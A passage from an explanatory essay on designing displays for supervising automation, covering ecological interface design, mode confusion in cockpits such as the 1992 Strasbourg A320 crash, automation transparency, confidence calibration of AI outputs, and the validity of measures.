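| Sound tank, emptying | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Leaking tank, automatic valve holding the volume steady | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row shows what Bainbridge called camouflage. The automation opens the inlet a little further to replace the lost water, so the volume stays constant and an alarm on the volume would never sound, but the wedge is as wide as before. On the aircraft with the fuel leak, a balance for tank 3 would have shown a similar gap, because the tank's gauge was falling although no engine was drawing fuel from it.

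### Configural displays

The slope of the line and the wedge are emergent features, visual properties that come from the arrangement of several elements and that no single element has. A configural display arranges its readings to produce such features and keeps the individual readings legible. John Flach, a psychologist who helped develop these methods, wants displays to show both the details and the overall relation. He writes in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* that researchers used to treat this as a choice between the two. One of his examples is a display for doctors that shows a patient's total cardiovascular risk and how much blood pressure, cholesterol and other values each contribute to it.

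An emergent feature helps only if it corresponds to something in the process. In *Graphical Interfaces to Complex Systems*, Flach and Bennett's (1992) main test of a graphical display is whether the constraints on its geometry reflect the constraints on the process. Suppose a designer drew the tank's inflow of 5 and outflow of 4 as two sides of a rectangle. The rectangle's shape would change strikingly whenever a valve moved, but its area, inflow multiplied by outflow, would not correspond to any quantity in the tank. The area would still be 20 if the two flows changed places and the tank began to empty.

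The reason to draw the relation, and not just print "0.6 missing", is that people make different errors when they judge by eye than when they calculate. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who gave people a task about the sizes of objects, to be done either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but their answers were more than ten times as widely spread as those of people who judged by eye, who were rarely exact but always close. A supervisor who glances at the wedge might take it for 0.5 or 0.7, while one who does the sum might misplace a decimal point. Vicente and Rasmussen do not claim that perception is always better, and a designer can also print the number next to the wedge.

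### From purpose down to parts

A power plant follows many physical laws, unlike the tank with its one simple law, so the designer has to decide which relations to draw. Vicente and Rasmussen call their method ecological interface design, after James Gibson's ecological psychology, which studied how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. The method begins with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts.

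Their standard example is DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water supply two heated reservoirs. The operator controls it with valves, pumps and heaters.

| Level | What it contains in DURESS |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Meeting the demand for water from each reservoir, one at 40°C and the other at 20°C |
| Abstract function | The balances of mass and energy: what goes in, what comes out and what stays |
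| Generalized function | Adding, storing and removing water; heating and cooling it |
| Physical function | The pumps, valves and heaters, with their settings |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like |

From any level, a supervisor can look one level up to see why something is there and one level down to see how it works. The heater is there to supply energy, which the reservoir needs to stay at 40°C. The effects of a fault travel upwards, so a leak in a reservoir disturbs the store of water, then the mass and energy balances, and finally the temperature and the supply.

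The hierarchy also shows connections that a diagram of the pipes does not. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 litres at 40°C. If the operator adds 25 litres at 10°C to meet a higher demand, the temperature drops to (100 × 40 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 34°C. Turning up the heater does not change the volume. Operators should therefore settle the volume first, or they will have to correct the temperature twice. In a study of a similar system that Vicente and Rasmussen cite, most people learned this after about 12 trials.

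The ecological display for DURESS shows the relation between energy and temperature as a diagonal line whose slope depends on the volume of water. A horizontal line runs from the energy scale to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale. If the temperature is wrong and the diagonal has moved, the supervisor looks for the cause in the flow of water. If the diagonal hasn't moved, the cause lies in the energy, and the supervisor checks how much is entering and leaving. A blocked valve appears lower in the hierarchy as a valve set to open with no flow through it. Showing the setting and the flow together also prevents the supervisor from mistaking the valve's commanded setting for its actual state.

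Vicente and Rasmussen argue for such displays mainly because they can help a supervisor notice faults that nobody has foreseen. Rasmussen's group at the Risø laboratory in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. Designers usually choose what to display by listing possible faults and asking what a supervisor would need to diagnose each, which leaves out the unforeseen ones. But a plant in working order obeys a known set of constraints, such as the balance of water in the tank, and a fault breaks at least one of them. If the display shows all the constraints, the supervisor has a chance of noticing the break even if no designer thought of its cause.

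Vicente and Rasmussen use the misleading pressurizer level at Three Mile Island as an example of what happens when operators cannot see such limits directly. They wanted a display to show operators that the coolant had reached its boiling point. They point to an overview display by Leo Beltracchi that plots a plant's water and steam on a graph of temperature against entropy, a quantity engineers use to follow how steam gives up its energy. One plant installed it and its operators liked it, though their satisfaction is weak evidence, as the expert user of vi showed.

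Ecological interface design adds two rules about the display's form to the hierarchy. The display should show each constraint with one visual cue that always means the same thing, so that a supervisor who reacts to familiar patterns will also react correctly in unfamiliar conditions. The supervisor should also be able to act on the display itself, for example by dragging the pointer that marks a valve's setting.

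### Drawing the limits

Balances show whether a process is behaving as it should. A supervisor often also needs to know how far the process can go, and a designer can draw that too. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, trace the idea to Gibson's account of driving, in which the driver compares a "field of safe travel" in front of the car with the distance needed to stop.

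If a car brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, and one ignores the driver's reaction time, this distance is

stopping distance = v² / 2a

A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres a second and 90 metres to stop from 30. If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from the lower speed but not from the higher one. At the higher speed, a speedometer and a distance meter would show only "30" and "60", while a display that marked the stopping point on a picture of the road would show it beyond the obstacle.

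van Paassen and colleagues describe a cockpit display that works in a similar way. Over a picture of the terrain ahead, it draws the steepest climb that the aircraft can keep up, so a pilot can see whether a mountain stands higher than the aircraft could fly. A separate box allows for the few seconds that pulling up takes. Those seconds are vital near a mountain and irrelevant to someone planning the next three hours of a flight, so the designer has to decide which span of time a display is for. Displays that support several spans at once, they write, still have to be designed.

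They also had a practical reason to concentrate on limits. Pilots, unlike a control-room crew, can land after a mechanical failure and leave mechanics to find the cause. Until then, pilots mostly reconfigure the aircraft, watch their resources and look for somewhere to land.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment on DURESS, which Vicente and Rasmussen summarise in their 1992 paper, compared two displays. One showed only the component settings and the variables the operator was supposed to control. The other added the higher levels of the hierarchy. Novices and people with expert theoretical knowledge watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time. In each run, the plant worked normally, had a single fault, or behaved in ways that no physical system could. Afterwards, the participants recalled the final values and said what state the plant was in. They had no training in diagnosis,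 no feedback and no list of possible faults.

Participants diagnosed the plant better with the fuller display, but it helped mainly the experts. Participants who remembered the higher-level variables well also tended to diagnose well, while memory for the component settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. The benefit probably depends on the user already knowing what a mass balance is.

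This is good evidence for showing the higher levels but much weaker evidence for showing them graphically, because the fuller display differed from the other in both content and form. Vicente and Rasmussen credit at least part of the advantage to the added content. A panel that printed the missing quantities as plain numbers might have done nearly as well. The participants also only watched, and had one session to get used to each display, whereas operators control a plant for years.

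Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente therefore designed a much longer test, described in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*. For six months, people ran an interactive version of DURESS using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the plant, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. A test this long can show whether a display still makes a difference after long practice or helps only beginners. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) write in *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* that laboratory studies have shown that ecological displays can improve performance in process control, but that a lack of tests in realistic settings was holding back the use of these displays in nuclear plants.

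The most realistic evidence comes from a laboratory in Halden, Norway, that has a full-scale simulation of a 1,300-megawatt Swedish boiling water reactor. Lau and Jamieson describe the simulation in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*. Researchers tested six licensed crews from a Swedish plant, comparing ecological displays of the turbine side of the plant with mimic displays, which show the equipment and its connecting pipes. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues report a marked advantage for the ecological displays when crews were monitoring for unanticipated events, and no difference on other kinds of task. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found that the ecological displays improved crews' situation awareness in scenarios that the plant's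 designers had not planned for and that no procedure covered, but not in scenarios where crews had procedures.

The pattern fits Vicente and Rasmussen's argument, since a crew with a suitable procedure has less need to work out which constraint has failed. But both results come from the same experiment, so neither replicates the other, and six crews is a small sample. The result also means that a buyer who tested such a display only on everyday tasks would probably find no benefit. The benefit depends on how often unforeseen events happen and how much harm they do, and both are hard to estimate in advance.

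### Bad sensors, missing sensors and full screens

The accuracy of a drawn balance depends on every sensor that feeds it. If each flow meter on the tank can be wrong by 2%, the inflow reading may be off by 0.1 litres a second and the outflow reading by 0.08. The display could then show a gap of up to 0.18 litres a second when the tank has no leak, even before allowing for errors in the volume reading. The designer can widen the lines into bands to cover these errors, but a leak smaller than the bands will be hard to see.

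A wide wedge is ambiguous too. The supervisor would see the same 0.6 if the tank were leaking, if the inflow meter read 5.0 when the true flow was 4.4, or if the outflow meter read 4.0 when the true flow was 4.6. A leak and a faulty meter are about equally likely to produce the wedge, so it doesn't help the supervisor tell them apart. It is strong evidence that something is wrong, which would be hard to see from three separate numbers, but the supervisor needs another reading to find the cause, such as one from a second meter on the inlet pipe with its own sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen accepted that real data are noisy and that nobody knows a plant's equations exactly, and called for research on how well people perform under those conditions.

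Missing sensors are more dangerous, because a designer may fill the gap by calculation. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter. The designer can estimate the outflow as the inflow minus the change in volume, which for the leaking tank gives 5.0 − 0.4 = 4.6. The display looks complete, but the estimate assumes that the balance holds, so the two lines will always coincide and the supervisor can't see the leak.

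A good diagram can also make people forget what it leaves out. Vicente and Rasmussen cite work by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues in which people estimated the likelihood of failures from a diagram of possible causes. When the researchers left out some branches, both novices and technical experts tended to ignore those causes. In a study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that a supervisor has to "trust the designer". If a lace breaks while someone is tying a shoe from the panel of 15 meters, the lace's tension would help explain the trouble, but the designer didn't think to show it. They argue, however, that the laws of conservation hold in every kind of fault, so a display that includes them is still of some use when the designer has overlooked the cause.

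The extra levels take up space. An ecological display of DURESS shows everything on the conventional display and more. In a cockpit, the old instruments stay too, because, as van Paassen and colleagues explain, instruments and pilots' training are so standardized that a new display must at first be added to the existing ones. Flach deals with clutter by nesting details within larger patterns, such as bars within a funnel, so that the supervisor can ignore the details until the pattern changes. This is plausible for a single tank, but whether it works for an entire control room depends on how many funnels the supervisor must watch at once.

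The analysis also takes a lot of work, and there is no set procedure for it. Each plant has its own hierarchy, and designers cannot draw one for a system without knowing the laws that govern it. Designers sometimes hope to save the effort by copying the look of a successful example. Flach says that people often ask him what an ecological interface looks like, and he considers the question a misunderstanding. The approach has produced displays for a water plant, a landing aircraft, a patient's heart and a battle, and they look nothing alike.

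Interviewing experts isn't enough either, in his view. One of his examples is a landing display that shows an aircraft's energy, which helps a pilot tell what the throttle and the stick each contribute to the descent. The idea came from engineers who had found that autopilots were more stable when they used energy as feedback. Most pilots were very sceptical that it would help them. An analyst who relied only on interviews with pilots, even one who followed Jones and Endsley's careful instructions, would probably never have put energy on the chart. The two methods work well together because analysts can learn from interviews which judgements the supervisor has to make, and from studying the plant which relations bear on those judgements.

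### Laws and intentions

The tank, the car and the aircraft obey laws that hold regardless of what anyone wants. Bennett and Flach (2013), in *Configural and Pictorial Displays*, call such domains law-driven and recommend configural displays for them. For intent-driven domains, such as mobile phones, where the activity depends mainly on what users want to do, they recommend pictures and metaphors that build on what people already know. An envelope icon helps users find their messages, but no law determines whether messages should come before photographs, and two users can reasonably want different arrangements.

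Many systems are governed partly by physical laws and partly by people's choices. Physics relates the energy in a DURESS reservoir to its temperature, but a person chose 40°C as the target. A designer could also draw the heat balance of the grandmother's living room and show how fast it ought to warm up with the boiler on. But the heat balance can't establish that 19°C is the right temperature for her, because her comfort is subjective. If the designer shades 19 to 21°C in green, that range will look like the same kind of limit as the rim of the tank.

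## Showing what the automation is doing, why, and how sure it is

A supervisor can know the exact state of a process and still be wrong about what the automation is doing to it. Suppose a thermostat has a "hold" setting, which keeps the room at the temperature someone last chose, and a "timer" setting, which does so only until the next programmed change. If someone turns it up to 21°C at noon, the display reads 21 on either setting, but on "timer" the room may be cold again by evening.

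Such settings are modes, which change how the automation behaves or what its readings mean. Mode confusion means believing the automation is in one mode when it is in another, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did with their GPS receiver. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods argue that each mode added for flexibility gives supervisors another way to do a job, but they also have to learn how the mode works, decide when to use it and keep track of whether it is on.

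Researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found 289 rules for the transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them, according to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005). Selecting a mode also does not always start it. In one case the article describes, a crew selected a mode for following a planned track, but the autopilot would switch to it only within 7.5 miles of that track. The aircraft never came that close, so the autopilot kept flying the old heading, and the crew probably never realised.

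### The descent near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people on board was nearing Strasbourg. The crew had planned to approach a different runway but had to change late. The new approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet at the right distance from the airport, but it descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of the normal 800 or so. About 45 seconds after starting down, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, and 87 people died.

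The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains how the crew could have confused the two numbers. The pilot could command a descent by entering an angle in degrees in the autopilot's flight path angle mode, or a rate in feet per minute in its vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and small window, and a push-button switched between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", because the window showed hundreds of feet. Small letters nearby showed which mode was on.

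The two commands are related by

descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

At a ground speed of 137 knots, or about 13,900 feet a minute, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of about 800 feet a minute. At the same speed, a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees. In 45 seconds, an aircraft loses 600 feet at the first rate and nearly 2,500 at the second.

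The crew may have mixed up the modes, but the inquiry could not establish the reason for the steep descent with any certainty, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), a chapter of the French official report. The commission rated it "quite probable" that the crew forgot to change the mode, changed it wrongly or set the wrong value, and rated a fault in the control unit "very improbable". However, a unit identified in September 1992 did have such a fault, which had corrupted a pilot's setting on its way to the autopilot. The FAA writes that the inquiry found a mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the inquiry's own wording.

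The inquiry was much more certain that the crew had not noticed the result. The aircraft was descending at four times the normal rate, with its nose unusually low and its speed rising. The Commission of Investigation partly blamed the pilots for missing these signs, because they hardly talked to each other and left out many required checks. Both were concentrating on lining the aircraft up with the runway. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when terrain is close. Air Inter had taken part in trials of an early version in the 1970s and decided against it because it gave many false alarms.

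The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) criticizes new aircraft for showing their modes in small letters and digits, which a pilot had to look at directly and then decode. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's horizontal position on a map, but no similar display showed its height above the ground along the route. The inquiry recommended showing the target value on each pilot's main flight display as well as on the control unit, and giving it in unambiguous units in the control unit's window. Airbus aircraft later showed a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", which would look wrong to any pilot expecting about 800 feet a minute.

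### The same error in a simulator

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether pilots would notice this error. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calling out settings for an experimenter to enter. They thought the study was about a head-up display, a glass plate in front of the window that shows flight data. On the fourth approach, the experimenter entered a descent rate of 3,200 feet a minute when the pilot had asked for a descent angle of 3.2 degrees.

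One pilot noticed immediately and had the mode corrected. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took control only about 500 feet above the ground, after losing about 2,800 feet, which would have been too late at Strasbourg. The other four flew into the ground.

All 12 were concerned about the steepening descent and rising speed, but only one worked out that the mode was wrong. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower flight path angle, although the autopilot was no longer following an angle. The pilots who took control didn't know the cause either. They sensibly planned to stabilise the aircraft first and look for the cause afterwards. A display can therefore prevent an accident without explaining the fault, if it prompts the supervisor to act in time.

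The experiment probably exaggerates how often a trained crew would miss the error. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, they had no second pilot to monitor the descent, and the experimenters deliberately drew their attention away from the mode display. The simulated window also showed "-32" for both commands, without the decimal point that the FAA describes. But real A320 crews had made the same mistake before the crash. Johnson and Pritchett describe an approach to Gatwick in 1988, where a ground proximity warning alerted the crew, and one to San Diego in 1990, where the crew recognised the error after about ten seconds.

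### Looking at a mode without understanding it

Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens recorded where 20 pilots from two US airlines looked during a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400, an aircraft they knew well. Mumaw (2000) explains in *What's it doing now?* that one reason for the study was that pilots select a mode on one panel but have to check another display to see whether it has taken effect, and some modes change without any action by the pilot. The researchers therefore planted false mode readings and unsuitable modes during the flight.

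The pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode display. They often did not check the modes they had selected or notice when the automation changed modes. The researchers attributed this partly to displays that made the automation's state hard to see and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes.

Getting pilots to look at the display would solve only part of the problem. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a test in which researchers put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude when it was time to descend. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the letters "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

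The nine pilots who looked at the letters may not have taken them in, or may have read them without knowing what they meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open, though many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure. Larger or brighter letters might have helped the seven who apparently never looked, but the nine who did might have needed a message such as "will not descend at the planned point".

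There is still little evidence on what good monitoring looks like. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a research review for the US regulator, found limited data on how pilots divide their attention between displays and limited guidance on how they should.

### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided it into three levels in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They adapted Endsley's levels of situation awareness, so that a supervisor would perceive, understand and foresee the automation's behaviour as well as the state of the world. For the aircraft that would not descend, the levels might look like this (the wording is invented):

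| Level | What the supervisor learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | What the automation is doing and trying to achieve | Holding 35,000 feet |
| Reasoning | Why it is doing this, and what constrains it | The altitude set by hand overrides the planned descent |
| Projection and uncertainty | What will happen next, and how likely that is | Will pass the planned descent point in 6 minutes without descending |

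The letters "VNAV ALT" belong to the first level. A pilot who knows the system well can work out the other two levels from them, but has to remember to do so. The projection saves the pilot that work and shows how long the pilot has to act. At Strasbourg, a display that projected the aircraft's path onto the terrain ahead could have shown that the aircraft would hit the ground well short of the runway, whether the cause was a wrong mode, a wrong number or a faulty control unit.

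The automation's current action is easier to interpret if the display compares it with a usual or earlier level. On the aircraft with the fuel leak, Norman suggested, the autopilot could have signalled that it was correcting the balance more than usual, or more than when the crew first engaged it. A bar could show how much of the autopilot's available correction is in use. If the bar rose from 10% to 60% over half an hour, the crew would have a reason to look for the cause while the autopilot could still compensate, and much more time to do so than if a warning first appeared at 95%.

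### What the transparency experiments found

Most experiments on transparency vary how much information people get about the automation, either between groups or between sessions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado and colleagues had people direct unmanned vehicles with the help of a program that recommended two plans for each mission. The program was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. People made better decisions when they also saw the program's reasoning, and better still when they saw its projections too. The added information did not slow their decisions or increase their mental workload.

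Koen van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 such experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people were responding to the automation's proposals or supervising its work. The results varied with the task, the kind of automation and how well the designers had integrated the extra information into the existing display. Because the review covers only 17 studies, which differ in so many ways, it gives designers reason to expect some benefit in general but not a way to predict how large it will be on a particular display.

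Evidence from working professionals is more mixed. For *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested transparency with licensed operators in nuclear control-room simulators and found that only some forms of it helped. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) mentions a nuclear-plant study in which operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. The operators were already responsible for this equipment and knew how to control it.

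A more recent experiment found better awareness without better performance. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves, slowed for some hazards, and stopped and signaled for help at others. They also flagged yellow cars as targets, sometimes wrongly, and the supervisor had to correct those errors. After one mission, each person reviewed their performance in one of three ways, then did a second mission.

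One group watched a replay with coloured outlines that showed when a vehicle was driving itself, slowing down, stopped or under human control. The second watched a plain screen recording, and the third heard only a spoken description. The outlined replay led to the largest gains in situation awareness, especially among people whose awareness had been low at the start. All three groups performed better on the second mission, with no significant difference between them.

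The experiment's design may explain why it found no difference. An experimenter told every group what they should have done, so even the group with only a spoken description got the most useful lesson. Text and sound also signaled when a stopped vehicle needed help, and a supervisor could respond correctly without knowing why it had stopped. Scores on the target task could reach only four points per mission, which left little room for a better understanding to raise them. People saw the outlines only between missions, so the study can't show whether the outlines would help during one.

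In general, understanding the automation improves performance only if it changes what the supervisor does. It makes little difference if the right action is already obvious, or if the supervisor lacks the time or control to act. Extra information can also do harm by taking attention from something more urgent. At Strasbourg, a long explanation of the autopilot's logic would have competed for the crew's attention during a 45-second descent.

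### When 90% means 70%

Chen's third level includes uncertainty, which automation often expresses as stated confidence, a probability or grade of certainty that it attaches to its output. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right. If an AI system marks 100 outputs "90% sure" and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a supervisor who accepted all 100 would expect 10 errors but get 30.

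Checking whether a system's stated confidence of 90% is accurate takes a fair number of cases. If it were accurate, the system would usually get between about 84 and 96 right in 100 independent cases, so 70 right would clearly show that the stated confidence is too high. With only 10 cases, a well-calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A supervisor who sees a few outputs a week could take months to notice that the figure is wrong.

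Once someone has measured the error, a designer can relabel "90%" as "70%". But a calibrated figure may still be of little use for deciding which outputs to check. In this invented example, two systems are each right 70 times in 100, and both are perfectly calibrated:

| System | Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on everything | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
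| B | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

A supervisor with time to check 50 of system A's outputs has to pick them at random, and will find about 15 of the 30 errors. With system B, the supervisor can check the outputs marked 50% and find 25. Confidence figures help a supervisor choose what to check only if they vary from case to case and are lower where errors are more likely.

John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this difference in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a program that helped them detect and respond to ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail need different responses, and the wrong one can make things worse. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall. The other half also saw its continually updated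 confidence in the current case.

The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the program's accuracy better. This is good evidence that an overall reliability figure isn't enough when each case needs its own decision. Unlike many users of AI systems, though, the pilots were experts with a real alternative to following the advice, and they could soon tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether their choice was working.

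In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence in each prediction helped people decide when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can improve on an AI system's doubtful predictions only if they have knowledge the system lacks, and the participants may not have had enough.

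The wording of an answer also affects how certain it seems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. Because a fluent paragraph seems confident even without a figure, designers have to test the wording as well as any number shown beside it.

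Calibration can also look perfect overall but fail for the cases that matter most. Suppose a system marks 100 outputs "90% sure", and 90 are right. Eighty of the cases are routine, and the system gets 78 of them right. The other 20 are unfamiliar, and it gets only 12 right, so the figure for those should have been 60%. If the system handles routine cases on its own, its supervisor will see mostly unfamiliar ones and find it much less reliable than its published accuracy suggests.

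### An accurate figure about something else

A supervisor who sees "90%" should ask whether the figure is accurate, and then what it is 90% sure of. Suppose a monitoring system is 90% sure that the vibration in a machine exceeds its limit, and the figure is well calibrated. The supervisor has to decide whether to stop the machine before a bearing fails. If bearings fail within a week in 20% of cases with excessive vibration, and in 1% of cases without it, then

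P(failure) = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.18

The 90% is the probability that vibration is above the limit, while the chance of failure is about 18%. Better calibration would not prevent a supervisor from reading the 90% as the chance of failure. The designer can avoid this mistake by displaying the 18%, if the data behind it are good enough, or by printing the full label, "vibration above limit: 90%".

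Sometimes no such calculation exists. An autopilot in vertical speed mode could correctly report that it was almost certain to hold 3,300 feet a minute. But the crew needed to know whether they wanted that rate, and the autopilot had no information about that beyond the command itself. Similarly, an AI system may give a 95% probability that a contract has a notice period of 30 days. A manager can use that figure to decide whether to reread the clause, but not whether 30 days is acceptable.

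### Choosing what to show, and when

A display can show information about the automation continuously or only when the supervisor asks for it. People ask only when they suspect something, so anything that can change without their knowledge should stay in view: the mode, how hard the automation is working to compensate, and its confidence if that varies. But the letters "VNAV ALT" were in view continuously and 16 pilots still missed their significance, so the display should also draw attention to important changes and show their consequences. The automation's reasons for its actions take longer to read, and a supervisor can usually call them up when a projection looks wrong, though there may be no time to do so in an emergency.

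A display can state the automation's confidence as a number or as a grade such as "high". A number lets supervisors set their own threshold for checking, and lets someone else compare it with the results later. But a number can look more precise than it is. If the system has handled only 20 similar cases, the difference between 83% and 87% isn't meaningful. A grade avoids this false precision, but two supervisors may understand "high" very differently unless the display defines it, such as "right in at least 90 of 100 similar cases". A designer who uses grades can still make the underlying numbers available, along with the number of cases they are based on.

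If there is room for only one explanation, the designer must choose between the automation's reasons and the limits of its competence. Reasons help a supervisor who can check them against something else, as people could when the program recommending plans lacked the commander's intent, but a supervisor who cannot check them may simply find them persuasive. Limits are more useful for knowing when to take over. In a 2007 report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a Boeing 757 captain described an approach on which the aircraft had to stay at or above 10,000 feet until a certain point. The first officer set a lower altitude and chose a descent mode called "flight level change", which did not account for such restrictions. The aircraft was down to about 9,400 feet slightly before it reached the point. A line on the display reading "does not observe the 10,000-foot minimum" would have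 helped the captain more than a full account of how the mode controlled the descent.

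## Choosing what to display when the criterion is subjective

A more accurate thermometer would not make the grandmother more comfortable. There are four separate gaps between a correct temperature reading and the conclusion that the room is warm enough for her.

Air temperature is only a proxy for a resident's comfort, which also depends on draughts, damp, her clothes and how long she has been sitting still. Starting the display's green band at 19°C was a choice about how much cold is acceptable. She may prefer fresh air or a smaller heating bill to another degree of warmth, so somebody has to weigh these against each other. The standard is also her own and can change. She might ask for 22°C, find it stuffy and settle for 20°C.

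A display meant to show whether something is acceptable, good enough, comfortable or fair can fall short in four ways at once, and each needs a different remedy. Research can improve a proxy, but it cannot choose a threshold or a set of weights. For those, a display can show what follows from each choice. If people's standards change with experience, they need to see real cases and be able to revise what they asked for.

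### How well a measure fits

Social scientists have long used methods for measuring things that nobody can observe directly, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied those methods to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call what is being measured, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalization. Every operationalization rests on assumptions. Even measuring height requires deciding whether shoes count, and a kitchen designer who uses standing height may put the worktop out of reach of a person in a wheelchair.

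A system's assumptions can cause errors even when its inputs are correct. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month period starting at the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and have their benefit cut, even though the system had recorded both payments correctly.

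Jacobs and Wallach propose two kinds of test. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results at different times when the construct hasn't changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is hard to explain by a change in his teaching. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to, and they stress that this is always a matter of degree. They divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies these to an invented "quiet" score, which a drone delivery company calculates from microphones under its routes.

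| Aspect of validity | Question | A check on the quiet score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Does a low pass over gardens score worse than a high one? |
| Content | Does the measure cover all of the construct, and nothing else? | Does it allow for pitch and time of night as well as loudness? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that have already passed such tests? | Do residents under low-scoring routes report more annoyance in a sound survey? |
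| Discriminant | Is it picking up something else? | Do some districts score well only because they have few microphones? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Do people under low-scoring routes keep their windows shut more? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already expect of the construct? | Do scores get worse when the company flies more often? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Does the company move its flights to where there are no microphones? |

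Agreement between measures can mislead if they share a flaw. On the *Royal Majesty*, the chart and the radar map agreed because both used the same GPS receiver. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending, which would tend to agree if they all counted arrests instead of crimes.

Many programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses select them by predicted cost, assuming that the people who need the most care cost the most. But a patient with poor access to care costs less than an equally sick patient with good access. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. Comparing the predictions with patients' health revealed the problem. Checking them against later bills would not have, because even accurate cost predictions would have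 led to the wrong selection.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' output. A "helpfulness" grade that barely changes between runs is reliable, but it isn't valid if it mostly reflects the length of the output.

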